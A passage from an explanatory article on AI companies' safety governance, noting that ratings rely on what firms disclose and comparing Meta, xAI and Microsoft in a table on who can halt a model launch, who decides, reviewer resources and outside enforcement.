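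A more serious problem is that companies choose what to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are true. A rater would have seen that Meta's approval process for chatbot rules involved several departments and a chief ethicist, and that the Deployment Safety Board had two companies checking each other. Both processes failed, and leaks exposed the failures. Ratings are better at finding missing rules than at showing that a company follows the ones it has, so readers should check a good score against court records, former employees' accounts and actual launch dates.

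### The three companies against the seven questions

| Question | Meta | xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which launches does the rule cover? | Documented: frontier models, for three kinds of catastrophe. Claimed: a risk review for new launches across the company. | Documented: frontier models, for four kinds of severe risk. Sexual images are not among them. | Documented: its most advanced models and other companies' models that it substantially retrains. |
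| On what conditions can safety staff stop a launch? | Documented: safeguards must be in place and tested if a model would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. | Documented: the risks must be "acceptable". Unknown: what level that is. | Documented: the risk must be medium or lower. There are no levels yet for loss of control or manipulation. |
| Who decides? | Documented: the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk. | Unknown. | Documented: executive officers or their delegates. Unknown: which ones. |
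| Who can overrule the decision, and must they record it? | Unknown, including whether the chief AI officer can approve a model that the director has refused. | Unknown. | Unknown. |
| What resources do reviewers get? | Claimed: enough staff, money and computing power. | Claimed by insiders: two or three safety staff for most of 2025. Unknown: the number now. | Unknown. |
| Has anyone used the power, at a cost? | Unknown. | Unknown. The documented limits on Grok's images followed a public outcry. | Unknown. Microsoft has admitted to one test without the joint board's review. |
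| Who outside can enforce the arrangement? | Documented: California can fine large developers that break their frameworks, and the European Commission can restrict models. | Documented: the same authorities. Ofcom is also investigating Grok. | Documented: the same authorities as for Meta. |
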